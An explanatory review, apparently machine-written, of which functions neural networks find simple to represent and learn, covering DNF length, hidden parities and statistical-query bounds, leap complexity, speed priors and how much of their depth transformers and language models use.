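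Each hidden neuron represents one bracketed clause. It has a weight of 1 for a variable that must be 1, −1 for a variable that must be 0, and 0 for a variable the clause ignores. For x₁ AND NOT x₂, the neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only when the clause is true. The output neuron returns 1 if any clause is true, and a final switch can reverse the answer. Since every non-zero first-layer weight is 1 or −1, the sum of the squared weights equals the formula's length. Mingard (2025) concludes in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that the smallest first-layer norm for a function equals the length of the shortest DNF for the function or its negation.

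Random weights in this network already tend to produce functions with short formulas. In 100 million draws of the weights with four inputs, the constant functions came up most often, and functions with long formulas were generally rare. Parity functions were rarer than other functions of the same length, so length did not fully determine frequency.

Weight decay adds to this preference. In the Bayesian posterior, it multiplies each function's probability by about e^(−λL), where L is the length of the function's shortest DNF formula and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Each extra variable in the formula therefore lowers the probability by the same factor. Mingard tested this by training networks with seven inputs on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible input combinations. When the target was the parity of four inputs, the network trained with weight decay learned the shortest formula, which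 has eight clauses, and got every unseen input right. Weight decay did not help with targets whose shortest formulas are very long.

A function can have a small circuit but no short DNF. The parity of seven inputs needs a DNF of length 448, but a circuit for it needs only 24 gates, counting NOTs. A truth table can also be highly compressible without having a short DNF. A table that repeats 0100 has a DNF of length 2 however many inputs there are, because its output depends on only two of them. A table that repeats 01001 compresses about as well, but its shortest DNF keeps growing with the number of inputs.

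Ordinary gradient descent cannot train this network because its weights can't change by small amounts. Mingard instead used a greedy search, which changes one weight at a time, and Monte Carlo sampling, which tries random changes and tends to keep those that improve the fit. The two methods gave similar learning curves.

### Circuits inside trained networks

Kratsios and colleagues prove that compact networks exist, Jacot bounds the circuit size from above at the optimum of a particular measure, and Buzaglo and colleagues describe typical randomly drawn networks that fit the data. None of these theorems is about how gradient descent behaves. Gradient descent can fail to find a much shorter solution, as it did in the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues.

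Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent provide some direct evidence. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on DNF formulas, then examined the signs of the weights. Variables in the same clause tended to have matching weights on a shared group of neurons, and each neuron in the group computed the AND of those variables. These patterns formed gradually during training and appeared much more often than expected by chance. For formulas without NOTs, Adler and colleagues could read the whole computation off the weights.

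Gradient descent had therefore found circuits that followed the structure of the target formula. These were not necessarily the smallest circuits available, because the networks computed each clause on several neurons and used the same neurons for several clauses. As the formulas grew, the groups of neurons for different clauses overlapped more and interfered with one another. Accuracy then broke down, and the networks did not seem to switch to another method.

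## Which simple functions can gradient descent not learn?

Gradient descent cannot learn some functions that have short programs and small circuits. The standard example is the parity of an unknown subset of the inputs. Suppose each input has 40 bits, and the label shows whether an odd number of 20 particular bits are 1. A short program can compute the label by listing those 20 bits and counting the 1s, and a circuit of 57 gates can also compute it. But the learner has to find those bits from labelled examples, and there are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 bits from 40. Identifying the right choice takes only 37 bits of information. Each correctly labelled example rules out about half of the remaining choices, so a little over 40 examples are almost certainly enough in principle.

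### Why the gradient carries so little information

If we write each bit as +1 or −1, a parity is the product of its relevant bits. When we multiply two different parities, any bit they share cancels, because its square is 1. For example, multiplying x₁x₂ by x₁x₃ gives x₂x₃, which is +1 on half of all inputs. The product is +1 exactly where the two parities agree, so any two different parities agree on half of the inputs, and a guess that gets 19 of the 20 relevant bits right is still correct only half the time.

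Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove what this means for the gradient. Let p be the network's output, y the correct label and g the derivative of p with respect to one weight. With the loss ½(p − y)², the gradient for that weight is

average of (p × g) − average of (y × g).

The first average is the same whichever bits matter, so only the second, the correlation between y and g, depends on the target. Different parities are uncorrelated, so we can picture them as perpendicular axes and g as an arrow whose coordinates along them are its correlations with the parities. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these correlations add up to at most the average of g². With N possible parities, the average squared correlation is therefore at most the average of g² divided by N.

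Summed over all the weights, the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/N, where G² is the average squared size of the network's derivatives. For 20 hidden bits among 40, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most G/370,000 in size. A batch of B examples estimates the gradient with a random error of about G/√B, so the batch would need about 138 billion examples to bring the error down to that size. The derivation applies to every architecture.

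In an experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a ReLU network with one wide hidden layer learned the parity of a random subset of its inputs when it had few of them. With around 30 inputs, its accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they trained it. They report the same problem with rapidly repeating functions of a weighted sum of the inputs, such as a fast sine wave in an unknown direction.

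### The statistical-query bound

A statistical-query learner has access to the data only through averages of quantities it selects, each correct to within a fixed tolerance. The gradient is a list of such averages, so limits on these learners also apply to gradient descent with noisy gradients.

For hidden parities, every query can be answered with the average gradient over the 138 billion candidates, as long as that average is within the tolerance of the true target's gradient. If the tolerance is 1% of G, the variance bound implies that the average falls outside it for at most 10,000 candidates. Each query therefore rules out at most 10,000 candidates, and ruling out all the wrong ones takes at least about 14 million queries. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound of order n^k queries for finding k hidden bits among n when the noise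 level is constant, though only about k log n examples contain enough information to identify the bits.

This bound doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture, but it assumes uniformly random inputs, a randomly chosen target and errors that an adversary may choose. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that an earlier theorem about gradient descent holds only for certain adversarial errors, although these can be exponentially small. The bound doesn't strictly cover normal training, because ordinary rounding errors aren't adversarial and SGD with small batches computes each update from only a few examples. The target doesn't always have to be random. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, cites a 2025 proof by Shoshani and Shamir that ReLU networks with one hidden layer fail even on a fixed parity when many bits are relevant.

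Other algorithms can learn parity easily. Each correctly labelled example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, in 40 unknowns that record which bits matter. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the unknowns in roughly 40³ = 64,000 steps. It works because it combines individual examples instead of averaging them, but it fails when even a small share of the labels are wrong. Researchers conjecture that every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k.

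### Progress under a flat loss

When a parity depends on only a few bits, there are far fewer possibilities. For example, there are 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four bits among up to 30 inputs. For nearly every combination of network design, distribution of starting weights and batch size, some learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs.

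Two results suggest that SGD was not finding the right bits by random search, even though the loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly, as it would in such a search. None of a million runs succeeded very early, whereas a random search would sometimes have done so. Widening the network also helped much less than running many random searches in parallel would.

A single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1 shows what happens instead. With the simplest loss, the size of the gradient for a bit's weight depends on the average of the label times that bit over inputs where most bits are +1. If the bit is relevant, it cancels and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, it joins the product, which then has k + 1 bits. Knowing that most bits are +1 gives more information about the shorter product. For 41 inputs, the exact formula gives these sizes:

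| Relevant bits | Gradient at a relevant bit | Gradient at an irrelevant bit | Examples needed for the relevant gradient to match the sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.0016 | about 130 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 0.00013 | about 190,000 |
| 20 | 0.00000009 | 0.00000008 | about 60 trillion |

These small differences add up over many steps, but the predictions remain close to chance until the network picks out all the relevant bits. Barak and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, the error under gradient flow is at least 49% for nearly all of training when there are three or more relevant bits and many inputs. In ordinary networks, they could see progress during the plateau by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

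Random networks almost never compute anything correlated with a sparse parity, so the function prior cannot explain why gradient descent can learn one. Gradient descent finds the relevant bits during training. The proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires special starting weights and batches of around n^k examples, but training sometimes succeeded in experiments with one example per batch. On larger problems, training time grew faster than results on small problems had suggested.

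### Staircases

Suppose that three relevant bits are hidden among 100, and compare two targets:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ takes more arithmetic to compute than x₁x₂x₃ alone, but it is much easier to learn. Its label correlates with x₁, so gradient descent learns x₁ first. Once the network's output depends on x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a strong gradient for x₂, and then x₁x₂x₃ produces one for x₃. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the label, so the weights have to align with all three bits at once.

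In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) measure this difference with leap complexity. They write the target as a sum of products of input bits and add the products one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new bits any product introduces, in the order that makes this number smallest. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3.

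They conjecture that with d inputs, the number of SGD steps grows as

d^(leap − 1), or as d if the leap is 1,

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, that means on the order of 100 steps for the staircase and 10,000 for the single product. Kernel methods, which rely on fixed features, get no such benefit. They need on the order of d³ features or examples for either target, because both contain a product of three bits.

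In an experiment with 100 inputs, the target was a sum of four products, of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The network learned these products in order, with a plateau before each new group of bits. The largest leap was 5 bits, from 9 to 14, so the conjecture gives about 100⁴ steps. If the target were only the product of all 14 bits, it would give about 100¹³.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD on some functions of Gaussian inputs. The conjecture assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows and that every step uses a new example. It also allows exceptions for special coefficients in the sum.

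### The same function with different training data

The training data can make a parity learnable without changing the function. Kim and Suzuki break a parity of 16 bits into 15 parities of two bits each, arranged like a knockout tournament. If training provides the correct value of every two-bit parity, the learner only has to find one pair at a time. With 40 inputs and up to 14 earlier results to choose from, there are at most 1,431 possible pairs, compared with about 63 billion possible sets of 16 inputs.

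A one-layer transformer can provably learn such a parity in a single gradient step if training provides these intermediate answers. Part of the network already computes the parity of any two bits, so it only has to learn which positions to combine.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar effect with images. Each example was a group of pictures of sloping lines, and its label depended on whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. Networks that also received a label for each picture learned the task within 2,500 steps. Networks trained only on the group's label did much worse as the groups grew, even after 20,000 steps, and made no progress once the groups were large enough.

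Changing the input distribution can also help gradient descent learn parities. Suppose each bit is +1 three-quarters of the time and the target is x₁x₂x₃. The label then has a covariance of about 0.19 with each relevant bit and zero with every other bit, so the relevant bits are easy to find. Paren cites a 2020 proof by Daniely and Malach that networks can learn parities under suitable non-uniform distributions.

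### Networks built to run a program

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove that SGD can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, given a network and starting weights designed for that purpose. The starting weights don't depend on the target function. The network works like a computer that uses some of its weights as memory, and each SGD step carries out part of the learning algorithm. For example, a network built to run Gaussian elimination could learn parity this way.

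This doesn't contradict the limits on gradient descent, because the construction uses one example per step. Abbe and Sandon prove that when gradients contain a little noise, the advantage over chance is at most proportional to

(1/m + C)^(1/4),

where m is the batch size and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets. For 20 hidden bits among 40, C is about 1 in 138 billion. With very large batches the expression is about 0.0016, but with m = 1 it is about 1 and rules out almost nothing. Averaging over many examples removes the details that an algorithm such as Gaussian elimination needs.

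Standard networks start from random weights that don't contain a learning algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The conjecture about leap complexity excludes networks built to emulate other algorithms. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that randomly initialised networks fail on any target whose correlation with random networks is small enough, even without noise. But their theorem shows that any limit on what SGD can learn must include conditions on the network, its starting weights or the noise.

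### Short, fast and unlearnable

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficiently trained network can learn a pseudorandom function from examples alone. Such a function uses a secret key to turn each input into a bit. Anyone with the key can compute it quickly, but without the key no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. With a 128-bit key, the function has a program only slightly longer than the key plus some fixed code, and a fairly small circuit.

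An efficient learner that could predict a pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance could also distinguish it from coin tosses. We would train the learner on some of the outputs and ask it to predict another, which it would get right only half the time if the outputs were coin tosses. Goldberg and colleagues use this argument to show that no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small circuit can compute, even with slightly better than chance accuracy. The argument assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist.

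Their survey also links learning to time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given number of steps. If an efficient algorithm could estimate this length well enough, another efficient algorithm could predict sequences generated by any short, fast program. This would be an efficient form of Solomonoff induction. Small circuits can be learned in polynomial time from examples with uniformly random inputs if and only if an efficient algorithm can distinguish a small circuit's labels on such inputs from random labels.

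Whether efficient learning is possible in general therefore depends on how hard it is to detect a short, fast description, not just on whether one exists. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that practical methods can learn arbitrary small circuits.

Some other hardness results rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. They lost that support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The statistical-query bounds don't rely on the hypothesis, and the result about pseudorandom functions relies on one-way functions instead. One-way functions could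 still exist, because a 3-SAT algorithm can take less than exponential time without running in polynomial time.

### Which measure predicts learnability?

Program length, Levin's Kt and circuit size poorly predict what gradient descent can learn, since a pseudorandom function is hard to learn but scores low on each compared with a random table. Formula size can mislead too. In *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to recognise valid colourings of a graph. The networks learned about 65% of the formulas perfectly for the smallest and largest graphs, but close to 90% for mid-sized graphs. The invalid colourings were random, so the task was probably much easier than solving a colouring problem.

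Sensitivity doesn't predict learnability well either. The majority function on 41 bits has an average sensitivity of about 5.1, compared with 3 for the parity of three bits. Yet majority is easy to learn, because every bit correlates with the label and a single neuron can compute the function.

When the inputs are independent, uniformly random bits and only a few are relevant, leap complexity is the best predictor of which simple functions standard networks can't learn by gradient descent. It depends on whether the gradient can reveal a few relevant bits at a time, which program length and circuit size don't measure. It also matches the known lower bounds for learners that can use only noisy correlations with the label. But it describes training on the final label alone, so it doesn't account for how intermediate answers help. It also doesn't apply directly to photographs or text, where the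 inputs are far from independent.

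## Do networks prefer computations that take few steps?

Leap complexity describes how easily gradient descent can find a function, not how long the function takes to compute. Running time could matter separately. A learner with a speed bias would favour a quick computation over a slow one even if both fitted the training data and training could find either. Theorists have defined this preference exactly for programs, in a way that distinguishes it from a time limit.

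### Charging for time

Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, assumes that whatever process generates our observations has limited computing resources, so data that take a long time to compute should be unlikely. Schmidhuber's speed prior gives each string the probability that the output of this procedure starts with it:

1. Start with an empty program and a budget of one instruction.
2. Whenever the program exceeds its budget, toss a coin. Heads doubles the budget, and tails ends the run.
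3. Whenever the machine needs a program bit that doesn't exist yet, choose the bit by coin toss and halve the budget.

To generate a particular program of ℓ bits, ℓ coin tosses must each give the right bit. Running the program for t steps also requires about ℓ + log₂ t heads, because each new bit halves the step budget. The program's probability is therefore about 2^(−2ℓ)/t.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant that charges for length only once:

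S(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ)/t over all programs that print x.

The negative base-2 logarithm of each term is ℓ + log₂ t, the quantity that Levin's Kt minimises. Strings that take more than a million steps to compute get at most one-millionth of the probability in total, because each of their terms is below 2^(−ℓ)/1,000,000 and the values of 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1.

Under this variant, a program of 100 bits that takes 1,000 steps has almost the same weight as one of 90 bits that takes a million, because ten extra bits and a thousandfold slowdown each reduce a program's weight by a factor of about 1,000. A hard limit of 10,000 steps would exclude the slower program. A limit of ten million steps would allow both, and the slower one would have 1,024 times as much weight, because it is shorter and a hard limit does not favour faster programs among those it allows.

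A predictor that penalizes running time loses little accuracy when a fast program generates the data. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints a million symbols in 10^12 steps. By the same argument, Solomonoff induction makes at most 1,000 mistakes on these data, and this predictor makes at most 1,000 + log₂ 10^12, or about 1,040. Filan and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute either speed prior.

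### A forward pass has a fixed running time

An ordinary network runs all its layers on every input, so computing a constant function takes as long as computing the most intricate function the network can represent. The number of layers sets the maximum number of sequential steps. Changing the weights cannot shorten a pass, but it can change the effective depth, meaning the number of layers whose computation affects the answer.

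Training could still favour a low effective depth indirectly. A computation with ten steps has to use neurons in ten layers, or carry its intermediate results through them, which leaves less width for the network's other computations.

Long stacks of layers also tend to lose information. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, and extra ReLU layers push random networks toward constant functions. *Attention is not all you need* (cited in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, 2025) reports that attention layers on their own lose rank "doubly exponentially with depth", so different positions in a text soon carry nearly the same information. Residual connections counteract this, but they also make it easy to bypass a layer.

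Weight decay may discourage deep computation too. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which grows from layer to layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that later layers therefore need larger weights to change this total by the same proportion as earlier ones do, and weight decay penalises large weights.

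The training signal for a deep computation may also be too weak for gradient descent to find it.

### Deep functions that training misses

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies networks that have to identify which points of a line segment remain after 35 rounds of removing the middle third of every remaining piece. A deep network can fold the pieces on top of one another, so that later layers handle them all at once. In the paper's construction, 71 layers of ten neurons are enough. A network with one hidden layer would need about 69 billion neurons, because the correct answer switches about 69 billion times along the segment and each neuron adds at most one bend to the network's output.

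Whether gradient descent can find the deep solution depends on where the gap points lie. If many lie in the wide gaps from early rounds, a shallow network can classify them, and training can build on that as it does on the first term of a staircase function. If all the gap points lie in the narrow gaps from the last round, shallow networks do hardly better than chance, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that deep ones then fail to learn too. A randomly initialised network has few bends, and almost certainly none falls inside the tiny intervals that contain the data. Its output is then a straight line on each interval, so the two classes' contributions to the gradient cancel. For the 71-layer network, initialised as the theorem specifies, the gradient over the whole distribution is exactly zero with a probability of at least 90%.

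They also trained networks on a two-dimensional version with five rounds. When the gap points were spread evenly over the rounds, deeper networks did better and a wide five-layer network made almost no errors. Accuracy fell sharply as the share of gap points in the finest gaps grew.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that gradient descent generally cannot train a deep network on a task where shallow networks do no better than chance. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves a related result for three-layer networks, under technical assumptions.

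These theorems describe what training can find, not which of two available solutions it prefers. They require only that a shallow network can do somewhat better than chance, so the function that training finds may still be deep. For example, *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a gradient method that trains one layer at a time can learn some functions that no shallow network can express efficiently.

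### Short paths through residual networks

In a residual network, a signal can pass through each block of layers or skip it, so a network with 54 blocks contains 2^54 paths from input to output. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 54-block, 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs. A typical path passes through 27 blocks, but the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. If each block cut the gradient to a quarter, paths of about 11 blocks would contribute the most. Veit and colleagues measured individual paths and concluded that most of the gradient comes from paths 10 to 34 layers long. They also found that a network trained using only these short paths performed about as well as the full network, according to *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016).

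When Veit and colleagues deleted a single block from the trained residual network, its accuracy barely changed, unless the block was one of the few that reduce the image's resolution. Even after they removed ten blocks, its error was only about 20%. In contrast, deleting any layer from VGG, an image network without residual connections, reduced its accuracy to chance.

This suggests that classifying these photographs doesn't require one long chain of computation. But the estimate multiplies the number of paths by the typical size of their gradients, so it doesn't account for how gradients from different paths may cancel. Veit and colleagues also note that residual networks improve as they get deeper, so the extra layers are useful even if few computations pass through all of them.

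### Easy images and simple features

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how many layers a network needs to reach its final classification of an image. After each layer, they classified the image by the labels of the 30 training images with the most similar activations. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this classification matches the network's final one and continues to match at every later layer.

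Clear, typical images had low prediction depths, while mislabelled or confusing images often had high ones. Among four datasets, the average depth was lowest for pictures of clothing and highest for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Prediction depths agreed well between networks with different random starts, and fairly well between similar architectures. Networks also tended to learn images with low prediction depths earlier in training, and classified new images of this kind correctly more often.

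Every image still goes through every layer, so the network saves no time on the easy ones. The results show that it often reaches an answer early when that is possible. Testing for a speed bias would require comparing a shallow and a deep function that fit the same data equally well, and the results don't include that comparison.

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) come closer to that comparison. They extracted 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image network trained on ImageNet, and tested how well a linear formula could recover each feature from earlier layers. A feature counts as simple if the formula can recover it from early layers onward, and complex if it can do so only near the end. Colours such as those of sky and grass were simple, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most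 complex. Complex features tended to become decodable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5.

Fel and colleagues found that after the first pass through the training data, the features that most influenced the network's decisions were no simpler than the others. By the end of training, the network relied mainly on simple features. The most important 1% of features also became less complex during training, so they became available in earlier layers. The training loss does not directly reward this simplification. Fel and colleagues compare it to Levin's search for short, fast programs.

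However, Fel and colleagues' measure counts a feature as available only when it can be extracted with a linear formula. An early layer might already contain the information in a form that can't be extracted this way, which they say clearly happens early in training. So some of the apparent shift may come from features becoming easier to extract rather than quicker to compute. They also studied only one network.

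### Shallow shortcuts to sequential tasks

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state after each. A two-state automaton, for example, can track parity. An automaton takes 100 steps to read 100 symbols this way, but *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can compute the same states with far fewer than 100 layers.

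Each symbol defines a rule that gives the next state for every possible current state. Two neighbouring rules can be combined into one without knowing the starting state. Combining 100 rules in pairs, then pairing the results, and so on, takes seven rounds. Some automata need even fewer layers. For parity, one layer is enough, because attention can count the 1s in parallel and the rest of the layer can work out whether the count is odd. Two layers can track a walker on a row of squares with a wall at each end.

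Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at a suitable depth was more than 99% accurate on new sequences, although training was unstable. More complex automata required more layers. In the walker task, some attention heads learned to find the nearest wall, as in the two-layer construction.

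*Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) tested automata that compute numbers, on sequences of 64 symbols. Pairwise combination would take six layers. Trained transformers reached the target accuracy for more than half of the automata, but the number of layers they needed didn't always match the theory.

The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found were fragile. On the parity task, accuracy fell when a sequence had an unusual number of 1s, which suggests that the networks had learned to count the 1s and had memorised which counts were odd. The networks also failed on longer sequences. LSTMs, which update their state one symbol at a time, had neither problem.

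A transformer with 16 layers cannot carry out 100 updates one layer at a time, so the shortcuts don't show a bias towards speed. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find a parallel solution when the network has too few layers for the sequential one. Testing for a preference would require a network with at least 100 layers, which could learn either solution. The shortcuts also reduce only the number of sequential steps, since combining rules for every possible state can take more arithmetic in total than following one state through the sequence.

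### How much depth do language models use?

Language models have dozens of layers, so they may be able to take more sequential steps than an easy question requires. Csordás and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, mainly on school mathematics problems. Layers in the second half of the model generally changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half. Skipping one of these layers while the model read the earlier text had little effect on its predictions for later words. The layers still mattered for predicting the next word, apparently because they adjust its probabilities.

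Csordás and colleagues also tested whether models make more use of later layers on harder problems, and found that they did not. The tests used questions that require several facts in a row and mathematics problems of varying difficulty, with 20 examples at each level. They then compared two separately trained models, with 28 and 48 layers, by predicting the larger model's activations from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best.

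This match is evidence against a simple speed bias. A network that preferred few steps could finish the work in 28 layers and leave the other 20 unused. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more and smaller steps, rather than use the extra steps for longer chains of reasoning.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found similar patterns in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. One of their measures marks the layer where the network switches from erasing features to strengthening them. On contest mathematics, this was layer 30 of 48 in three versions of the 14-billion-weight model, including one trained to write long chains of reasoning. Their other measures are less stable, as they acknowledge. With one of these, the effective depth of a small model was layer 20, 1 or 24, depending on the set of problems.

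Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that such studies missed differences because they averaged over many words and controlled difficulty only loosely. Their own test used short stories about family relationships, and the model had to combine two to ten facts to give a one-word answer. To see at which layer the answer emerged, they decoded each layer's activations as if that layer were the last.

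In some of the larger models (7 to 14 billion weights), the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also bad at the task. In another test, Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original activations at a single layer and word, which showed where the model used the information. Models generally used more layers to combine information from longer stories.

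Further training on the task made the difference clearer when Curth and colleagues let all the weights of smaller models change. Answers to harder stories then emerged in later layers, especially in the larger of these models. But the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. When the researchers allowed only small changes to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and handled longer stories, but answers to easy and hard stories emerged at about the same depth. These results support the idea that different tasks compete for a network's layers.

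How much of a model's depth appears unused also depends on the task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* reports that removing early layers does the most damage to word prediction and information retrieval, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating text.

### When training uses the extra steps

Csordás and colleagues found that models they trained from scratch on mathematics problems used later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, a design that repeats the same layers, and stronger still when the model didn't have to predict the wording of the question. A model with repeated layers can learn an operation once and reuse it at later steps, whereas an ordinary transformer has to learn it separately in each layer.

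Using more depth didn't always improve results. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, MoEUT got 63% right when it wasn't trained to predict the questions and 36% when it was. The ordinary transformer got 48% and 41% in the same two cases.

Grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later learns the general rule, is tentative evidence against a strong bias toward few sequential steps. A lookup table needs few sequential steps, so training with such a bias should keep the table rather than replace it with a rule that first places numbers around a circle and then combines them. Training nevertheless replaces the table, apparently because the rule needs smaller weights. This does not count against a bias toward few total operations, because the rule may need fewer of them than a large table does. The evidence about sequential steps is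 only tentative because both solutions fit into the same one-layer network and take the same time to run.

### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

For some tasks, a fixed number of layers is too few however a network is trained. One such task is tracking the order of five objects as each symbol in a sequence rearranges them. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length if its width grows only polynomially with the length and its numerical precision only logarithmically. The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve with a fixed number of levels. NC¹ allows the number of levels to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but uses ordinary gates with two inputs.

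The same automaton was among the 19 that transformers learned to follow for 100 symbols. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a single depth that works for every length but allows a network deep enough for a particular length. Combining rules in pairs takes seven rounds for 100 symbols and only 20 for a million. A limit on depth can stop a network from learning a slow function, but it doesn't show whether the network would learn a faster one instead if it could represent both.

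### Letting training set a price on time

In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each token, a word or part of a word, takes another pass through the network, and the model can read it on later passes. A 48-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 48,000 layers in sequence. A model can track the five objects by writing down their order after every rearrangement, so each pass has to apply only one rule. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out such steps, with attention biased toward recent symbols. These transformers remained accurate on the sequences where the shortcuts had failed, including longer ones.

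The main drawback is that little information can get from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Looped networks avoid this bottleneck because they pass all their activations from one repetition to the next. Csordás and colleagues also note that a model may not learn to write out steps that people usually omit from their writing, such as routine arithmetic.

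Both methods make running time variable, so training can charge for it. Penalising computation time, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, is otherwise impossible for a network that always runs the same layers. With chain of thought, a simple length penalty gives each response the score

score = reward − c × number of tokens,

where c is the price of one token. If a correct answer earns 1 and c is 0.0001, writing another 1,000 tokens is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being correct by more than ten percentage points. In a looped network, the number of repetitions takes the place of the number of tokens. Alex Graves's adaptive computation time, which Csordás and colleagues cite, lets a network decide how often to repeat a step and adds such a charge to the loss.

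The form of the token penalty determines which computations training favours. Under the formula above, going from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens adds ten times as much to the penalty as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the penalty depended on the logarithm of the number of tokens, as Kt depends on the logarithm of running time, both increases would add the same amount. A maximum number of tokens would again be a hard limit, with no reward for finishing early. Rewarding only correct answers, with no token penalty, puts no direct pressure on a model to be brief.

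A length penalty also counts only the steps that a model writes down. Training could move work into the layers of each pass, which the penalty doesn't count, until the network has no more layers to use. Hu and colleagues found no extra depth per token in models that reason at length, but those models had learned to write more, not less, so the finding doesn't test this possibility.

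## What do transformers and language models find simple?

Most experiments on the bias toward simple functions have used plain multilayer networks, but language models are transformers, which use attention to move information between positions in a text. At each position, an attention head scores the positions it can access, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information stored there. The rest of the layer combines this average with the information already stored at the current position. In most language models, each position can access only itself and earlier positions, while in an encoder it can access the whole input.

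An attention head computes a weighted average of its inputs. If it gives equal weight to 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only about a thousandth of its range. A head can also put most of its weight on a few positions, so a transformer can easily compute a function that depends on three or four bits. Functions that depend strongly on every bit are harder to compute, and sensitivity measures this dependence.

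### Majority and parity on five bits

Sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips that change the output, is 5 for the parity of five bits, because every flip changes it.

Majority returns 1 when at least three of the five bits are 1, so flipping one bit can change the output only when the bits are split three to two. Ten inputs have exactly three 1s, and flipping any of those 1s changes the output. Another ten have exactly two 1s, and flipping any of their three 0s changes it. That makes 60 changes across the 32 possible inputs, or a sensitivity of 1.875, compared with an average of 2.5 for a random truth table.

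The gap widens with length. On 101 bits, parity has a sensitivity of 101 and majority only about 8.

### Transformers compared with LSTMs

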